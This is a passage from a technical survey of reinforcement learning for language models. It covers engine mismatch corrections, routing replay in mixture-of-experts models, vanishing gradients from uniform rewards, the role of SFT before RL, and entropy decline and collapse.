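One reason is that the gradient still comes from the training engine. In a test on the first ten training steps, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved the wrong way when the inference engine evaluated the updated model, but none did with VeXact. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that developers need to improve the inference engine's version of the model because users receive that version.

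### Truncated importance sampling

The simplest correction multiplies each token's gradient by the exact mismatch factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$. This can make training noisier, because the factor is huge for a few tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured these factors in a mixture-of-experts model after RL. Its bound on the noise was more than twenty times as high with this correction as without any.

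Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Yao and colleagues introduced to language model training in 2025, caps the importance-sampling factor at a constant such as 2. It compensates for the mismatch between the inference and training engines without removing it, and leaves staleness to PPO clipping. The cap adds bias by giving too little weight to tokens that the inference engine sampled too rarely. Even without the cap, TIS corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for differences in the prefixes that the two engines would generate.

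Yu and colleagues show that the bias mainly affects low-probability tokens. Suppose the odds of a token are four times as high in the training engine as in the inference engine. If its probability in the training engine is 0.01, the ratio is 3.97, and a cap of 2 roughly halves its weight. If its probability is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.03, and the cap has no effect. Their alternative tightens the cap for more probable tokens. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, it had the highest average score of the methods they compared.

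Correcting the ratio for a whole answer would remove the bias, but Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow exponentially with the answer's length.

The Qwen team tested the token-level correction on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 4,096 math problems and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They sampled in 8-bit precision (FP8) and trained in 16-bit precision (BF16) to make the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 answers. With one update per batch, REINFORCE with a ratio cap of 5 was the most stable method and scored best on 90 competition problems. Without the correction, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the final score.

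TIS matters less when the two engines compute nearly the same probabilities. In the 2026 talk, Yao and colleagues report that it did not always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the differences were small, though it did no harm.

TIS can also fail when the mismatch is severe. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with an 8-bit sampler whose stored intermediate results used only 4 bits. TIS reached 12 per cent accuracy on the training problems. Their own method, score centering, reached 30 per cent by calculating the expected drift at each token and subtracting it. With milder rounding, the two methods were almost equal, at 51 and 52 per cent. Score centering removes drift but still measures which tokens lead to reward under the sampler's distribution, so it worked best combined with importance sampling when the answers were very stale.

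PPO clipping doesn't replace these corrections. In experiments on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Marek and Ryabinin found that training with clipping survived when they updated the sampler only every 64 steps, but collapsed with an 8-bit sampler. The staleness factor starts at 1, and clipping can limit how much it changes as training moves the policy. But rounding errors can produce extreme ratios before the policy has moved.

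### One ratio for the whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. GSPO multiplies the whole answer's advantage by $s$ and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The GSPO paper argues that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does.

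GSPO makes training less sensitive to both factors without reducing either. If one of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of 900 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s$ is only 1.0017. In GRPO, that token's gradient would be 900 times too large if the answer had a negative advantage. In GSPO, the same answer would keep a nearly normal weight. If the answer had a positive advantage, GSPO would drop it from the update because $s$ is above the clipping limit.

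That limit has to be much tighter than in GRPO. The GSPO experiments used a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, which still allows the probability of a whole 4,096-token answer to rise about fivefold. GRPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 would allow it to rise by a factor of about $10^{324}$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, warns that forgetting to change the range can silently ruin a run.

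The bias comes from taking the $T$-th root. In the earlier example, where every token has a ratio of 1.001, the answer's exact weight is about 60 but $s$ is 1.001. GSPO therefore doesn't perform the exact whole-answer correction that motivates it. It also divides the gradient by the length of the answer. In later experiments, the Qwen team identified this division as a source of bias in token-level training.

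GSPO still worked well in practice. On a model from the Qwen3-30B-A3B family with four updates per batch, it trained stably and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same compute. GRPO needed an additional technique, routing replay, to train properly. GSPO did better even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens, which suggests that many of GRPO's token-level gradients were mostly noise.

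The same paper reports that collapsed GRPO runs were often impossible to rescue, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. An earlier checkpoint may therefore not be a good place to resume training.

### Routing replay

Routing replay records which experts processed each token and makes the model use the same ones during training. The router's weights can still change, and the model still learns how much to rely on each recorded expert.

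The Qwen team distinguishes two versions of routing replay. Vanilla routing replay, or R2, records the training engine's routing choices under the old weights. It reduces staleness but not the differences in routing between the engines. Rollout routing replay, or R3, which Ma and colleagues introduced, records the inference engine's choices and so reduces both. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and slowed training by only 3.45 per cent.

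Ma and colleagues compared R3 with other methods over 180 training steps, starting from either the base model or an SFT version of it. The table gives the highest average score on four mathematics benchmarks during each run, and the step at which the run collapsed.

| Starting model and updates per batch | Method | Best average score (%) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, 8 updates | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
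| | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| | GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | None |
| | GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | None |
| After SFT, 1 update | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | None |
| Base model, 1 update | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | None |
| | GRPO with R3 | 70.7 | None |

No run with R3 collapsed. Because the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, they understate the damage from collapse. Small gaps, such as the one between GSPO and GRPO with R3, could be due to chance. Adding TIS to R3 lowered the score in both settings with one update.

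R3 also helped on software engineering tasks. GRPO without R3 collapsed after about 90 steps and solved at most 31.8 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems, while GRPO with R3 remained stable and reached 38.6 per cent.

Replay adds bias because it trains the model with experts that its current router might not choose. After training, the model goes back to choosing its own experts. R2 doesn't affect the first update on each batch, since the old and current weights are still the same, but R3 can affect every update because the inference engine may have chosen different experts from the start.

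The Qwen team tested this trade-off by making two, four or eight updates per batch. Training with two or four updates collapsed early if they left out either replay or clipping. R2 did better than R3 with two updates. R3 did better with four or eight, and R2 could not keep training stable when the answers were very stale. R3's extra bias was apparently worth accepting only when the answers were stale enough.

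With one update per batch, the Qwen team saw no improvement from R3, and training still collapsed without the importance correction. Ma and colleagues, however, found a large benefit from R3 without any such correction. The Qwen team suggests that the results differ because Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps and sampled in BF16. The second reason seems especially plausible, because replay keeps the choice of expert the same but doesn't remove the rounding errors inside each expert, and 8-bit sampling makes those errors larger.

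Another method, RSPO, lets the router change but gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed a lot. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that RSPO was more stable than existing methods on mathematics. The lower weights limit the noise, but the model also learns less from those tokens.

### Predicting the routes

Recorded routes become outdated as the router learns. If the updated router would choose an expert that is missing from the record, that expert receives no training on the current batch. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting which experts the router will prefer after the next few updates.

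Their method adds a small predictor to each router. When the system records the routes, the predictor adjusts the old router's scores, and the system stores the experts with the highest adjusted scores. Training then replays these choices. After the first update on a batch, the predictor learns to match the current router's probabilities, and the system uses the updated predictor when it records routes for the next batch.

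Dong and colleagues compared this with R2 on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics competitions.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with predicted routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

The improvement over R2 was much smaller on two other models, at 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and less than 1 point on OLMoE-1B-7B.

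Better prediction may not explain the whole gain on the Qwen model. By the end of training with two updates per batch, the stored experts fully matched the current router's choice in 76.9 per cent of cases for GRPO, 88.8 per cent with R2 and 91.5 per cent with predicted routes. Moving from GRPO to R2 improved the match by about 12 points and accuracy by less than 3, whereas moving from R2 to predicted routes added less than 3 points to the match but more than 9 to accuracy. More runs with different seeds would show how much of this is due to chance.

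Prediction reduces staleness and should reduce the bias from frozen routes, but some bias remains. The predicted experts can differ from those the current router would choose and from those the old router would have chosen.

### Making the two programs agree

Higher or matched precision reduces the mismatch factor itself, but not staleness. Unlike the methods above, it does not change any token's weight in the objective.

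Many systems use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with little precision. FP16 also has 16 bits but is more precise over a narrower range. Marek and Ryabinin report that using FP16 in both engines greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Yao and colleagues found the same when they used 32-bit numbers in the inference engine's output layer.

Matching the formats can help even at low precision. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that BF16 training with FP8 sampling produced a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both effectively removed the part of the mismatch caused by the different formats and sped up training, but it makes the training calculations less precise. Exact agreement, as in VeXact, avoids this loss of precision but requires a fixed order of calculation, which slows sampling.

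*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch also depends on the weights reached in training, and that smaller updates can suppress it. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the mismatch grew during training. After 60 steps of GRPO on the SFT model, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10 per cent of tokens. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01 per cent.

It is still unclear how much mismatch a long run can tolerate. Marek and Ryabinin note that one group found FP8 sampling stable with only a token-level correction, while Microsoft's runs diverged despite BF16 sampling and efforts to reduce the mismatch. They suggest that drift accumulates, so a small mismatch takes longer to cause visible damage. In their tests with three levels of artificial noise, one method collapsed after about 160 steps at the lowest level, 80 at the middle and 20 at the highest.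 If ordinary rounding errors act the same way, they are another reason not to assume that a run will stay stable because it has been stable for a long time.

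## Rewards that carry too little signal, and what supervised training beforehand changes

Even if the sampling and training software agree exactly and every answer comes from the current model, RL learns only from differences in reward. When a model fails or solves a problem on every attempt, the rewards don't distinguish one answer from another. SFT doesn't have this problem because it trains on reference answers. That is one reason developers usually run SFT first, although how much it helps varies between experiments.

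### Groups in which every answer scores the same

As noted earlier, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the group contains $G$ independent answers. The probability that they all score the same is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate on the problem | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
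| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.00003 | about $10^{-19}$ |

A problem the model solves 99% of the time is as likely to produce a group of samples with no training signal as one it solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, easy problems therefore stop contributing to training, while the hardest ones may never have contributed.

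Two sets of problems can have the same average reward but differ in how often they produce a gradient. Suppose a model solves each problem in the first set half the time. In the second set, it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both sets have an average reward of 0.5. With 16 answers per group, nearly every group in the first set produces a gradient, and none in the second does.

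In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends logging the share of groups in which every answer is right and, separately, the share in which every answer is wrong. In an early run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. In another, on the Countdown number puzzle, every answer failed because a limit of 256 tokens cut it off. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward eventually came close to its maximum.

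A training run can be working even when many of its steps produce no gradient. Verma almost stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70 per cent of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

Developers can discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. ScaleRL, a training recipe covered in a later section, also filters out uninformative prompts. Filtering keeps the batch useful, but finding a success still takes just as many answers. At a success rate of 0.01, developers must sample about 108 answers on average to get one group of 16 with mixed results.

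Larger groups don't solve the problem either. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared groups of 5 and 64 answers on problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Final accuracy was similar, but the small groups needed much less compute to reach it. A rough calculation suggests this is because smaller groups produce more mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, from the same number of answers. At a success rate of 0.05, 64 answers split into groups of five give about 2.9 mixed groups on average, while one group of 64 gives at most one.

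### Why the gradient shrinks with the spread of rewards

Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that even the exact expected gradient for a prompt is small when the rewards for that prompt vary little. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

$$\|\nabla J_x(\theta)\| \leq 6\,T\,\kappa\,\sigma_x^{2/3}$$

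Here $J_x$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers, and $T$ is the answer length. The factor $\kappa$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the model still performs badly.

This follows from the REINFORCE formula. With the average reward $J_x$ as a baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - J_x)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. If almost every answer earns nearly the average reward, then $r - J_x is almost always close to zero, so the gradient is small. The result carries over to PPO because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the first update on each batch.

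A small example shows how this produces a plateau. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and training adjusts only the log-odds of the right one. The SFT gradient is $1-p$, and the exact RL gradient is again $p$ times that. Starting from a success rate of 0.001 with a step size of 1, SFT reaches 0.5 in 8 steps. RL needs about 1,000 steps, and its success rate stays below 0.01 for about 900 of them. For most of that time, the reward curve looks as if the run has finished learning. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for simple linear models, where RL's training time grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ and SFT's grows only with $\log(1/\sigma)$.

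GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In this example, with groups of 16, its average gradient is about 0.037 at a success rate of 0.01 and about 0.48, 13 times larger, at 0.5. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't close the gap either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute little compared with the others.

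To rule out poor sampling as the cause, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. RL still took unreasonably long to learn the labels that the initial model almost never chose, whereas SFT learned them quickly.

The language model experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny and old by today's standards. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the model often continued the passage instead of answering before it was fine-tuned. RL alone reached a training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or rewarding high entropy did not improve the results of RL alone. With 40 per cent of the usual SFT steps and only 1 per cent of the examples, RL still reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after full SFT. The model apparently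 needed SFT mainly to learn what kind of output the task required.

### How a run with little signal can get worse

In one of Verma's runs, the rewards gave no signal, and the model got much worse instead of staying the same. The run trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The model issued commands in an isolated environment and earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The training had no KL penalty or other protection against falling entropy. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

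Verma explains that in almost every group, all the attempts failed, and that the model fell back on a short, safe output. The reward can't fully explain the change in length, because long and short failures both earned zero. A likelier explanation involves the few groups that contained a success. In a group of 16 with one success, GRPO gives the successful answer an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. The update then makes every token of that one lucky answer more likely, including its mistakes. Since most groups contribute nothing, a handful of such answers can determine the direction of the whole update. Adam can enlarge these updates, because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients, which have mostly been tiny.

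The lack of signal also explains why the model would not recover. A four-token output cannot repair a bug, so once the model writes almost nothing else, every answer in every group fails. With every advantage at zero, training cannot make longer answers more likely, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

This is one author's account of small-scale experiments on one or a few graphics cards, and the collapse happened in a single run. The account doesn't rule out other causes of the collapse, such as differences between the sampling and training software. Several of the next five runs changed more than one thing, although Verma describes them as changing one thing at a time, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate.

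Those later runs show that stability and learning are different problems. Adding a KL penalty and limiting the updates that most reduced entropy kept the next run stable. Another run gave partial credit for activity such as producing code changes, so fewer groups had the same reward for every attempt. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but its average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. Partial credit had given the model something to learn, but mostly not how to repair bugs, and only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test.

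### Tool use and corrupted control tokens

SFT can raise the success rate before RL begins, which should make mixed groups more common. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models completing tasks by calling software tools over several turns. The models trained on 300 tasks and earned a reward of 1 only for completing a whole task correctly. The table gives average success rates (%) on separate test tasks.

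| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with one correct answer added to each group | 1.5 | 0 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections on the attempts | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Training with GRPO alone destroyed the performance of both models. The researchers traced the failure to control tokens, the markers that open a tool call or end a turn. Fragments of these markers began to appear in ordinary text, and eventually the Qwen2.5 model's output was almost entirely markers.

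RL had damaged the collapsed Qwen2.5 model's use of one tool-call format, but the model kept its underlying ability to use tools. On another benchmark, with that benchmark's own tool-call format, it scored 24.75 per cent, close to the original model's 26.0. With the format used in training, it scored zero, while the original scored 31.6.

SFT before RL prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5. A stronger reward signal may be part of the reason. If the success rate were 3.5 per cent on every task, all eight attempts would get the same reward in about 75 per cent of groups, compared with about 23 per cent at the rate after SFT. But SFT also taught the model where the control tokens belong, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. RL after SFT raised the score by only half a point.

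With Qwen3, SFT raised the success rate to 20 per cent, but it had fallen to zero by the end of the RL that followed. Hao and colleagues scored the last checkpoint of each run, so their result doesn't reflect an earlier period in which this model did better than with GRPO alone. They blame a mismatch in format between the two stages. Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The RL software turned this off by inserting an empty reasoning block, which the SFT examples lacked, so by their account SFT had prepared the model for a slightly different task from the one in RL.

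Adding a correct answer to each group didn't help either, even though it gives the group both correct and incorrect answers when all the model's own attempts fail. The added answer came from the reference data, but the importance ratio was computed as if the model had sampled it. The paper suggests that such answers shift the model's output distribution too quickly, so training can become unstable even when there is plenty of signal.

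Alternating between RL and SFT worked better. After a period of RL, Hao and colleagues collected the tasks on which every attempt had failed and ran SFT on correct solutions to those tasks. SFT therefore supplied a gradient on tasks where GRPO had none. The best Qwen2.5 result also used reflections written by a stronger model, so it drew on more outside help than the other methods.

SFT also made the model dependent on the format of its training examples. The Qwen2.5 model trained only with SFT scored 24.1 per cent on the second benchmark in the familiar format but zero in the unfamiliar one.

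### The best SFT score can be a poor start for RL

Developers often start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy, but that checkpoint can do worse after RL than less accurate ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model with different versions of the SFT loss, then gave every copy the same RL training on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that performed best before RL applied the loss only to tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability. After RL, it performed worst, below ordinary SFT.

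They attribute this to the difference, described earlier, between reference text and the model's own text. During RL, the model may rarely reach the positions on which SFT trained it. For example, a reference solution might open with a clever substitution that helps only after 50 lines of algebra the small model cannot do. SFT makes the model more likely to try the substitution, and during RL it then gets stuck whenever it does.

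Their method, PEAR, gives each token a weight based on whether the model could plausibly write the rest of the solution:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the solution and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. If each of the 100 tokens after a given token is 5 per cent less likely under the model being trained than under $\pi_\beta$, the given token's weight is about 0.005, so SFT mostly ignores it. The method also limits the individual ratios and the final weights to prevent extreme values.

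The table gives success rates in per cent on a second set of logic puzzles, all after RL.

| Base model | No SFT | Ordinary SFT | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Ordinary SFT made a large difference on these puzzles, and so did the choice of SFT loss. PEAR's benefit was smaller in mathematics, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after RL from 35 to 41 per cent. Before RL, PEAR sometimes scored no better than ordinary SFT, so a developer who compared only those scores could have rejected it. Kang and colleagues had similarly found that extra SFT epochs can raise accuracy before RL but reduce the gain from RL.

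### RL without SFT

Bansal and colleagues tested how early in pretraining RL can work without SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20 per cent of them mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints from throughout pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2 per cent to 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL when the SFT data had one solution per problem. When the SFT data included all of the roughly 23 available solutions per problem, SFT followed by RL was more accurate than RL alone.

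A success rate of 2 per cent can still give RL some signal, because these runs used 32 answers per group. If every problem had that success rate, nearly half the groups would contain at least one correct answer. The true share may have been lower at first, because the 2 per cent figure comes from prompts containing eight worked examples, and the trained models were tested without any.

The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model with some seeds, and the 18 per cent figure comes from a successful run. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, accuracy barely changed and the model became less likely to solve a problem in 32 attempts, although the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run. On separate validation problems, the failed run's reward stuck at about 0.1, the partial credit for correct formatting, which had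 again taught the model something other than the task.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone scored lower than SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher but did not gain more from RL. Checkpoints that solved more problems before RL generally scored higher after it.

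Bansal and colleagues also ran SFT and RL in parallel. At each step, they used separate optimisers to compute an RL update and an SFT update, then applied the average. At every checkpoint, this gave the highest chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts among methods with one reference solution per problem. Accuracy on a single attempt was lower than with RL alone or SFT alone.

This seems to conflict with the failure of mixed groups in the tool-use study, but the two methods used reference solutions differently. The parallel method kept them out of the RL calculation and gave them an ordinary SFT loss, while the tool-use experiment treated them as if the model had sampled them. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't prove which difference mattered.

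### When different starting points end level

Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team found that the choice of starting point hardly affected final performance once RL was stable. They fine-tuned three versions of a small experimental mixture-of-experts model, each on solutions from a different model (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b). All three versions then went through the same RL training, with routing replay and answers of up to 65,536 tokens. The team recommends concentrating on RL itself rather than the details of the SFT stage.

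This conflicts with the large differences that Zhang and colleagues measured after RL, but the experiments varied different things. The Qwen team changed which strong model wrote the solutions, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed the loss, sometimes to versions that ignored many tokens. Their RL also included a KL penalty, which could preserve differences between the starting models.

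The amount of RL may matter even more. In the earlier example with two answers, a model that starts with a success rate of 1 per cent is above 99 per cent after 500 steps, while one that starts at 0.1 per cent has reached only about 0.2 per cent. After 2,000 steps, both are above 99 per cent. Whether the starting point appears to matter therefore depends on how long the experiment runs.

The same reasoning helps explain why RL without SFT worked on grade-school problems but left small models below 3 per cent on logic puzzles. The pretrained model could already solve some of the school problems, while the puzzles were probably much further from what the small models had learned. The reasoning doesn't explain the Qwen3 collapse in the tool-use study, where the success rate after SFT was high enough to provide a signal. That run was unstable, and the Qwen team's conclusion applies only to stable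 training.

These explanations are plausible but untested. A direct test would be to continue RL on the checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues ranked until every run levelled off, then check whether the ranking held. The Qwen result comes from one model and three starting points, all trained on solutions from strong reasoning models, so it doesn't show that a model with a poor start would catch up.

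## How reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs and can then collapse

RL can also fail when the rewards are informative. Training makes successful answers more probable, so the model samples them more often. RL improves a model through this feedback loop, but the loop also concentrates probability on answers that were already likely.

People often use the word "collapse" for three different effects. The first is a fall in entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability less widely. The second is a fall in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@k for larger $k$ can fall while pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises. The third is the lasting fall in performance defined earlier, and only this one is collapse in the sense used here. A model can lose most of its entropy without collapsing, and can even become more accurate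 as it does so.

### Two correct answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are both correct, C is wrong, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.2 and C has an advantage of −0.8. The exact gradient on each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.16 for C. A's logit rises faster than B's, though both are correct, because the model samples A more often.

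The table follows the exact gradient with steps of size 1.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| After 1 step | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| After about 60 steps | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| After about 570 steps | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

B's probability rises at first and then falls, although B is correct throughout. The success rate still climbs from 0.8 to 0.999, so the narrowing does no harm on this prompt. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training reaches the same probabilities in about 35 steps instead of 570. SFT on a dataset containing A and B equally often would settle at 50 per cent for each.

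Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this effect for any number of answers in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, and attribute it to the RL objective itself. Expected reward multiplies each answer's reward by its probability, so that probability also appears as a factor in the gradient. They conclude that the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially, even if the answers are equally good.

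The equation is right, but "exponentially" overstates how fast the ratio of A to B grows. The logarithm of the ratio grows at the rate $(p_A - p_B)\,p_C$, which shrinks as C disappears. In the table, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.8 in about 60 steps, then takes about 500 more to reach 9.5. Even with only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the ratio would eventually grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

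Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group, which would bring A and B to 50 per cent each. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version found all four. The method requires software that can distinguish outcomes. If a mathematics problem has one correct final answer and the software compares only final answers, every correct solution in a group has its reward divided by the same number. GRPO's normalisation then cancels that division, so the method would not preserve different ways of reaching the same answer.

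### Locking on to a worse option

The table used exact gradients, under which the better answers always gain probability. With sampled updates, training can instead settle on a worse option. Researchers study this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to choose between two options, one with a fixed reward of 1 and the other with a fixed reward of 0. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. With the baseline set to −1, even the option with zero reward has an advantage of +1, so choosing it makes the agent more likely to choose it again. In 100 trials at each of three increasing step sizes, the agent ended on the worse option 5, 14 and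 22 per cent of the time, respectively.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds and a step size of 0.5. If it picks the worse option three times in a row, the probability of the better one falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The chance that it never tries the better option is about 24 per cent.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduces the "committal rate", which measures how quickly an algorithm concentrates on an option that it keeps sampling. It proves that natural policy gradient commits too quickly to guarantee finding the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's expected reward as a baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient finds the best option.

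Ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what language model training uses, is safer in theory. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that it converges to the best option with a constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any learning rate. But both results assume unlimited training. If the better option is very rare, a real run may end long before the model samples it.

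GRPO's baseline also gives some protection. If all eight answers in a group open with the same approach, their advantages sum to zero, so the update leaves the probability of that opening roughly unchanged. But the update can't make a better approach more likely if no answer in the group used that approach.

### Why entropy usually falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give an approximate formula for the change in entropy after one small policy gradient step of size $\eta$:

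$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(y),\; \pi(y)A(y)\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the more probable answers also tend to have higher advantages. RL then shifts more probability to answers that were already likely, and entropy falls. For the first step in the A-B-C example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.032 nats, and the actual fall is 0.035 nats.

RL can also raise entropy. In the opening section's example, the only correct answer had a probability of 0.1, and one RL step raised entropy from 0.80 to 0.83. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the token probability at which the effect reverses. If training raises one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, entropy rises if that token's probability is below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy in nats,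 and falls if it is above. With an entropy of 0.5 nats, the threshold is about 0.61.

Entropy therefore falls in most runs because language models tend to be right more often when they are confident. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems.

### Does low entropy limit performance?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Averaged over the models, 73 per cent of the total fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

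$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. By this formula, reducing entropy from 1.0 to 0.9 adds $0.26a$ to performance, while reducing it from 0.1 to zero adds only $0.11a$. Performance can't exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. For Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

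This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a model improves by using up entropy, because many simple formulas will fit two quantities that both change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies with other models, or with answers from other sources, found different patterns.

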